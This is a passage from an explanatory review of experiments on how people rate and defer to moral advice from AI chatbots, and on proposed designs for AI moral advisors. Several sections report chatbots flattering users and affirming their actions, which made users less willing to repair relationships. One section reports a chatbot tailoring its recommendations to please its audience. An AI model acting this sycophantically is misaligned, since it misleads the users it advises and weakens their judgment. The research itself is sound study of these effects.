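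| The dilemma and both pieces of advice, with true labels | Which piece is more useful to the reader? | 46.8% |
| The dilemma and both pieces of advice, without labels | Which piece is more useful to the reader? | 53.7% |

The rise of 19 points between the first two conditions may partly reflect a change in the question's wording, as Meincke and colleagues acknowledge. Someone can find a chatbot's answer more useful and still prefer to discuss a problem with a person. The researchers had predicted that people would view AI advice more favorably once they saw how good it was, but the two conditions differed in both what people saw and what they were asked.

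The comparison between the last two conditions is cleaner because only the labels differ. Labeling lowered the AI's share by about 7 points. This is *algorithm aversion* in the strict sense, meaning that people rate advice lower because an algorithm produced it, even when it is as good as a human's. The 27.4 percent figure is weaker evidence of aversion, since people who have seen neither answer may reasonably expect an expert to do better. The 46.3 percent who chose Appiah's advice without labels can't have been showing algorithm aversion, as the paper's abstract claims, because they didn't know the source of the advice.

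In four of the dilemmas, seeing the advice made people less likely to choose the AI. These were less emotional cases, such as whether it is all right to move unattended beach gear. Appiah said clearly what to do, while the AI's advice was more abstract.

In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) found a related pattern with older models from the GPT-3.5 family. Their 230 participants read human and machine answers to scenarios, guessed the source of each answer and said whether they agreed with it. People agreed more with answers they believed were human, whatever the true source.

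This pattern is consistent with algorithm aversion, but participants guessed the source themselves, so they may instead have assumed that answers they liked came from a person. In emotionally difficult dilemmas such as the bridge case, participants agreed more with the machines' answers than with the humans', yet they tended to attribute answers they found acceptable to a human source. Meincke and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see true labels or none, so their 7-point difference is better evidence that knowing the source matters.

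Garcia and colleagues also had a model rewrite some of the machine answers to be shorter and include typos. The rewritten answers were harder to identify as machine-written and did no better than human ones in the difficult dilemmas, which the researchers take as a sign that polish had helped. However, the original versions of those answers had no significant advantage in the difficult dilemmas either. Only answers from the newer of the two models did, and the researchers did not rewrite those, so this experiment provides little evidence about the effect of style.

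Aversion to AI may depend a good deal on which human it is compared with. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-5.5 with another online participant instead of a famous philosopher. People decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest had no discussion. The researchers truthfully told those who chatted whether their advisor was an AI or a human.

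Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, by 0.9 to 1 standard deviations on each quality. The human advisors wrote much less, averaging 65 words per conversation against the chatbot's 525. Only 64 percent of the people they advised believed they were talking to a human, but the chatbot's lead remained among those who did.

Recognizing the AI also did little to lower its ratings in *When AI Gives Advice* (2025). Expert raters compared model answers with Reddit comments on questions about well-being. They rated the model answers higher, even though they flagged them as AI-generated far more often than the comments.

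The chatbot received high ratings in the donation experiment, but its advice did not significantly change how much people gave. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, with no significant differences between the groups. A chatbot can also be rated lower than a person without being less persuasive. Landes and colleagues found that people trusted a philosopher more than ChatGPT but were not more persuaded by him, and in the 2023 trolley experiment, labelling the advice as a chatbot's did little to reduce its influence.

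### Does a higher rating mean more expertise?

Dillion and colleagues wrote in their preprint that language models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". Ratings support that conclusion only if raters can recognize expertise, and there are several reasons to doubt that they can do so reliably.

People like being told they are right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which online readers had judged them to be wrong. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned people to an AI that affirmed what they had done or to one that did not.

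People rated the flattering answers about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted that AI more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they had been right, and less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In the live conversations, they were 10 percent less willing to do so than people who got the less flattering AI. If good advice should have helped them see the other person's side, their ratings favored the worse advice.

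Flattery raised quality ratings by 0.46 points on a seven-point scale in the live conversations and by 0.64 in the imagined ones. In the main experiment by Meincke and colleagues, ratings of GPT-4 and Appiah differed by only 0.11 points when the advice was unlabeled. The scales are not identical, but flattery seems to have a large enough effect to change which advisor is rated higher when ratings are close.

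Flattery probably did not determine the results of the comparisons with the undergraduates and with Appiah, because those raters were reading about other people's problems. It is a more serious concern when users rate their own chatbots. Maier and colleagues found that the chatbot affirmed what the person was doing in 87 percent of its conversations, while human advisors did so in 47 percent of theirs. Participants noticed that the chatbot agreed with them more, and they thought advisors of either kind were less manipulative the more those advisors agreed with them.

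That experiment also gives a better idea of how much more sycophantic chatbots are than people. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models affirmed users' actions about 50 percent more often than humans did, but Maier and colleagues object that most of the human answers came from Reddit, where arguing is the norm. The objection does not apply to the experiments on flattery, which compared one AI with another.

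The chatbot also adapted its recommendations to its audience. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly how to divide the £97, it gave everything to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, its suggested donations averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90. Perhaps this was tactful, since a suggestion to give away the whole prize might have achieved nothing. But it is hard to reconcile with the hope that a machine would be an impartial advisor, and people gave the chatbot excellent ratings.

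Appiah had a different explanation for his near-defeat. According to Terwiesch, as reported in the business school's online magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, he attributed it to the AI's persuasiveness and to the AI having found a "cultural average". The second idea explains how an AI could win without giving wiser advice. Suppose 60 of 100 raters hold the common view of a dilemma, 40 hold a less common one, and everyone prefers advice that matches their own view. Advice based on the common view wins 60 to 40, whichever view is better supported. Agreement was one of the measures on which GPT-4 had a larger lead over the undergraduates, which is at least consistent with this explanation.

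Raters also see models respond only to problems that someone has already written up clearly. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested whether that makes models look better than they are. They had six models and a group of laypeople analyze short moral scenarios, then asked other laypeople to compare the answers in pairs. On 12 scenarios from published research, four of the six models beat the human answers at identifying the morally relevant details, and none did worse.

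The researchers then wrote 12 new scenarios without morally loaded language and surrounded the important details with irrelevant ones. On these, three of the six models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3) did significantly worse than the laypeople at picking out what mattered, and none did better. The statistical analysis gives each model a score *β*, with the human answers set at 0, and the chance that a rater prefers the model's answer to the human one is 1/(1 + *e*^−*β*). GPT-4o's score of 0.33 on the published scenarios therefore means a 58 percent chance, and Claude's score of −0.35 on the new ones means 41 percent.

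The differences are not huge, and all six models are now well out of date, so we can infer little from them about how a current chatbot would do. The results do suggest that a good rating on a tidy dilemma may not carry over to an account typed into a chat window by a troubled person, who may mention the most important detail only in passing. A letter in *The Ethicist* is much closer to a tidy dilemma than to such an account.

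Kilov and colleagues also included professional philosophers in the second experiment, and lay raters judged the philosophers' answers no better than the laypeople's on any of the five skills tested. Training in moral philosophy may not help with everyday cases, or it may help in ways that lay raters cannot see. In the second case, their ratings are also a poor measure of a chatbot's expertise.

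## Whether people weigh the reasons or defer, and what follows for artificial moral advisors

Someone who changes her mind after reading a chatbot's advice may have judged its reasons to be good or just taken its word. Philosophers were debating whether this difference matters in ethics long before chatbots existed.

### The case against moral deference, and a reply

One drawback of deference is that the belief stays dependent on the advisor. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) point out in *Rage against the authority machines* that someone who has only a friend's word that it is raining loses her grounds for believing it when she learns that he is unreliable. If he had pointed at the window instead, she would have seen the rain for herself.

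The philosopher Alison Hills argues that deference can give people moral knowledge but not moral understanding. A child who accepts on authority that she should not steal from a friend has learned something true, but if she doesn't see why stealing is wrong, she can't explain herself to others or work out what to do in a case nobody has told her about. Robert Howell objects that a person who becomes vegan only because a philosopher friend told her to may be doing the right thing, but the act does not come from any virtue of hers. Iskra Fileva adds that people owe it to their community to use their own moral judgment, because those who only defer are free-riding and leave the authorities' mistakes uncorrected. She allows that deference is sometimes fine.

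The main reply is that deferring to a better judge produces better decisions. In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) point out that people accept the judgment of pilots and surgeons over their own. Someone with good reason to think that an AI system knew better about moral matters would have good reason to defer to it too. Suppose the laptop seller judges 70 percent of her dilemmas correctly and her advisor judges 80 percent correctly. If she always defers, she gets 10 more in every 100 right, so her uncle might well prefer that she defer.

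But if the advisor is right only 60 percent of the time, the same habit leads her to get 10 more cases wrong in every 100, and she may have no way of knowing which kind of advisor she has. When two dermatologists disagree about a mole, a biopsy can settle it. Schuster and Kilov see no comparable test for moral experts, and they doubt that anyone can identify the real ones in advance. The argument from better decisions therefore requires at least that people defer more to reliable advisors than to unreliable ones, which experiments can test.

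### Three experiments on everyday dilemmas

The laptop dilemma was one of six that Landes and colleagues gave to 189 people in their first study. On the 100-point scale, people who read the selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read the altruistic advice. Advice labelled as the philosopher's was not detectably more persuasive than advice labelled as ChatGPT's, though he was rated more reliable (58 against 51 out of 100). The margin of error is wide enough that the label could have changed the 13-point effect by around 10 points in either direction, so this study alone can't show that labels make no difference.

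A second study, with 490 people, provides better evidence. Participants judged either the laptop dilemma or a similar one about a used car, then tried out AdviceAI, which was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to be either very useful or useless. When one participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the quality of the useless version at −33 and the useful one at 38. Everyone then judged their original dilemma again after reading advice presented as AdviceAI's, which was really the sensible text from the first study.

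| Advice on the dilemma | Shift after a useful AdviceAI | Shift after a useless AdviceAI |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 17.6 points toward the selfish option | 17.6 points toward the selfish option |
| Altruistic | 6.2 points toward the altruistic option | 11.5 points toward the altruistic option |

These shifts are calculated from the estimates in the paper's statistical model. The total effect of the advice was slightly larger for the useless advisor (29 points against 24), and given the margin of error, the useful advisor's effect could be at most about 5 points larger. This weakens the argument that such advisors lead to better decisions, because people gave almost no weight to the advisor's record. However, the last piece of advice was sensible, and ratings of the useless version rose to about zero after it, so some participants may have decided that AdviceAI had started working.

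The third study, with 663 people, varied the reasons. Everyone used the helpful AdviceAI, and everyone got selfish advice on the test dilemma, in one of three forms:

- **Good reasons.** The same four sentences as before.
- **No reasons.** A recommendation to "sell the laptop for more money", followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to make up the length.
- **Absurd reasons.** For example, that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if they sold for only $200, and that fortune-telling squirrels approve of the higher price.

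The bare recommendation moved people 7 points toward the selfish option, and adding good reasons did not make it significantly more persuasive. Absurd reasons moved people 7 points away from the selfish option, which the researchers had not predicted.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to the chatbot one answer at a time, as long as nothing in the answer looks badly wrong. They compare this to how people glance over a chatbot's code or troubleshooting advice and try it out if it "seems good enough".

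### How strong the evidence for deference is

The non-significant difference between good reasons and a bare recommendation is not evidence that their effects were equal. The averages and test statistics in the paper imply that good reasons moved people by about 10 points and the bare recommendation by 7. The margin of error on that 3-point difference runs from roughly −1 to 7, so good reasons may have added nothing or may have doubled the effect.

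The "good" reasons were also weak. In the first study, people rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100 on average, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice. Someone who weighed the case for an extra $100 and found it weak would behave much like someone who ignored it. Participants in the third study did notice whether AdviceAI gave reasons, since they agreed more that it had given good reasons when it had given some. But the obvious follow-up is to repeat the study with altruistic advice, which people rated much higher.

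The bare recommendation may also have contained a reason. It included the uncle's offer of $200 and the $300 that the website might bring, which is the whole case for selling online. Landes and colleagues treat this information as neutral because participants had already read it. But in their own example of persuasion by reasons, a friend reminds a bike buyer of her flat commute, which she already knew about. The absurd advice also included both prices, yet it pushed people away from the sale, so a reminder of the price gap is probably not enough to persuade anyone by itself.

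Participants' accounts of their own reasoning don't settle whether they weighed the reasons or deferred. Most said that the advice had not affected their answer, and they rejected the idea that a recommendation from AdviceAI was itself a reason to change it. Those who got good reasons reported more rethinking than those who got none, but their answers did not change detectably more.

### Advice as a way out of a dilemma

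Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2026), in *Justification optional*, found the same pattern with much higher stakes. Their 1,269 participants read the bridge dilemma and an answer for or against pushing the stranger. The answer came with or without an argument and was attributed to either ChatGPT or a moral advisor. People accepted advice without an argument as readily as advice with one. This was true for both sources, so if this is deference, it did not originate with chatbots.

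The two experiments have different weaknesses, which makes their agreement more convincing. Unlike Landes and colleagues, Krügel and colleagues did not match the length of the answers. They also analyzed only people who could recall the advice and its source, which, as in their 2023 experiment, risked making the groups less comparable. But they tested advice in both directions, whereas Landes and colleagues tested only selfish advice in the study on reasons.

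Krügel and colleagues suggested, after seeing their results, that advice offers an easy escape from a dilemma, but they did not test this explanation. A test might compare hard dilemmas with easy cases, or a chatbot's recommendation with the result of a coin toss. The response to the squirrel advice is weak evidence against the simplest version of the idea, since people who only wanted to be done with the question could have accepted that advice too. But few people are desperate to escape a question about a laptop, so the explanation might still hold for the bridge dilemma.

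Wolff (2026), in *What Should (A)I Do?*, ran four studies on sacrificial and everyday dilemmas and found no meaningful difference in influence between AI and human advisors. In one study, participants got advice from both at once. When the two disagreed, people went by what the advice said and how helpful it seemed, and the source made little difference. Wolff concludes that people use advice as a mental shortcut. The results fit that conclusion but also some weighing of reasons. In the sacrificial dilemmas of the first study, deontological advice reliably changed decisions and utilitarian advice hardly did, so participants were not following whatever anyone recommended.

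Together, these experiments make it likely that much of the persuasive effect comes from the recommendation itself and that reasons add less than philosophers would hope, though they may still add something.

### What this does to the shared premises

The philosophers' proposals assumed that the advisor is consistent and impartial, that users can tell good advice from bad, and that they accept advice on the basis of their own reasoning.

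Current chatbots do not satisfy the premise about consistency. Their verdicts change with wording and order, and *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the format of the request changes them most. Developers may be able to fix this, but a consistent model can still have poor judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for the quality of its moral arguments. Its verdicts became firmer and more stable, but it also accepted users' framing more often and got worse at identifying the morals of fables. A user who tested that model by asking it the same question twice would trust it too much.

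Users can tell good advice from bad to some extent. They can recognize nonsense, and they rated the selfish advice far below the altruistic advice. But recognizing poor advice did little to protect them from its influence. In the second study by Landes and colleagues, judgments changed by an average of 22 points after selfish advice and 15 after altruistic advice, although people trusted the selfish advisor less. Part of that gap may exist because people tend to start on the altruistic side and so have more room to move toward the selfish one.

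With the reservations above, the evidence counts most against the premise about users' own reasoning. That premise also matters most to anyone who agrees with Hills, since a user who skips the reasons gains no understanding from them.

Defenders of artificial moral advisors can reply that nobody proposed ChatGPT for the role. In Nautilus' *Can AI Help Us Be Better People*, for example, the proposers of the Socratic assistant stress that it would never tell users what to do. Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, agrees that general chatbots were never meant for this job. He worries that they mostly affirm their users' ideas, whereas critical judgment develops through the kind of resistance a good friend or teacher provides.

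This is a fair reply about consistency and impartiality, which are properties of the machine. It is less convincing about the other premises because the same people would be using the purpose-built advisor, so a better design would have to change how they treat advice.

### Judging the designs

An advisor that only gives verdicts, which Landes, Voinea and Uszkai call an "authority machine", invites deference. If a bare recommendation persuades users about as well as one with reasons, adding an explanation to each verdict would not reliably make them think. The design is defensible only if it leads to better decisions, and then someone other than the user has to establish that the advisor is reliable. That may be possible in a field with agreed ethical guidelines, such as parts of medicine, but it is much harder for dilemmas about promises within a family.

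Advisors that apply the user's own principles also give verdicts, and someone still has to check that the verdict follows from the principles. An experiment by Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, shows that the same value can support opposite verdicts. The researchers had a model defend both options in each of eight everyday dilemmas by appealing to the same value. A parent who puts her family first could turn down a promotion to be with her children, or accept it because the money would support them. If an advisor tells her that her principles require one of these, it has made a contestable choice on her behalf. She may be especially unlikely to notice, because the advice is presented as following from her own values. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai suspect that users would feel their moral work was done once they had set up the advisor.

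Another, more encouraging result from Park and colleagues suggests that people care about an advisor's reasons and don't just look for agreement. When 121 people were asked which of three AI advisors they would consult, 40 percent of selections went to the one that argued from the participant's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favor. The other two each received about 30 percent, including one that matched the participant's values in both its reasons and its decision. However, the researchers inferred the favored decision from a questionnaire about values, so participants may sometimes have wanted the "opposite" decision. The study also measured only which advisor people would choose, not whether they would think about its advice. Participants rejected all three advisors 12 percent of the time for consultation, but 38 percent of the time when the advisor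 would act for them.

A Socratic advisor is the best answer to the problem of deference because it gives users no verdict to follow, but the laptop and trolley experiments did not test one. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai favor the Socratic design but note that a question can still imply a verdict, as in "are you *sure* you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" The Socratic assistant would ask users for their own solution first, but they can still be swayed afterward. All the participants in the AdviceAI studies gave their own answer before they read the advice, and many still changed it.

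*Beyond argumentation* comes closest to a trial. It reports two preregistered experiments with 5,000 participants on disputed US policies. In a Socratic dialogue, an AI asked people to spell out the arguments for their position, while the comparison groups did other tasks, such as having an AI correct their grammar. People with extreme views on gun regulation, abortion and voter identification became more moderate after the dialogue and donated more across party lines. They felt as much in control as the comparison groups did.

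These results are good for compromise but less good for the philosophers' hopes. The trial's registration, Braley's *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (2025), lists better arguments as the aim, but people's arguments did not improve, though they did consider more alternative perspectives. The effects only partly persisted after a month and hardly spread to issues the dialogue had not covered, whereas Hills values understanding because it helps with new cases. The effects were also concentrated among people who were unsure of their views and easily swayed by cues from political elites, so deference may have played a part even here.

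Moderation is an awkward measure of success. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, point out that a person who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale about immigration may have reconsidered, grown tired or deferred. Their prototype, CONSIDER, aims to help users understand their own position better rather than move them to the middle. It asks them to state their view on a subject such as abortion and confirm a summary, then argues steadily from an opposing set of values. Sixteen experts tried it in February 2026, but its effects on users remain untested. The developers list the risks that users will become more entrenched, try to win the argument, or adopt the system's wording in place of their own.

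Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, go further and propose replacing the single advisor with a system of several AI mentors. This might reduce deference, since a user whose mentors disagree can't follow all of them. The closest evidence is Wolff's study with two conflicting advisors, in which people did pay attention to the content of the advice.

### Remedies for the chatbots people already use

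Labelling advice as a chatbot's seems to have little effect, since the source mattered little in all these experiments. A label may still be worth having for the sake of honesty.

Declining to answer moral questions would prevent chatbots from influencing users, but only because they would give no advice. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT influences users' judgment more than people think*, Krügel and colleagues proposed this in 2023, with balanced answers as an alternative. They also recognized that a chatbot can learn to spot the trolley problem but may miss an everyday dilemma. A seller who asks where to get the best price for a laptop, and mentions her uncle in passing, has asked a moral question that looks like a shopping question. Refusal would also leave people who have nobody else to ask without help.

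Giving both sides looks better on the evidence, although none of these studies tested a single chatbot answer that did so. It removes the bare recommendation, which seems to account for much of the persuasion. But it would not guarantee neutrality, because a chatbot can argue one side more persuasively than the other.

The evidence here gives little support to the popular suggestion that people need **digital literacy**, or knowledge of how chatbots fail. The people who got the advice about potted plants had just seen how bad AdviceAI could be, yet minutes later it influenced them as much as it did everyone else. Krügel and colleagues therefore think people may also need ethical literacy, meaning practice in moral reasoning. Their suggestion would make sense if people also defer to human advisors, but it is untested.

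Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* recommends evaluating each piece of moral advice carefully, whether from an AI or a person. It warns that advice with plenty of justification can seem especially compelling. The experiments suggest that advice with no justification deserves just as much suspicion. Talking with chatbots more may not teach people to be suspicious. In research on misinformation, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that talking to an AI corrected people's false beliefs but did not give them a lasting ability to spot new falsehoods.
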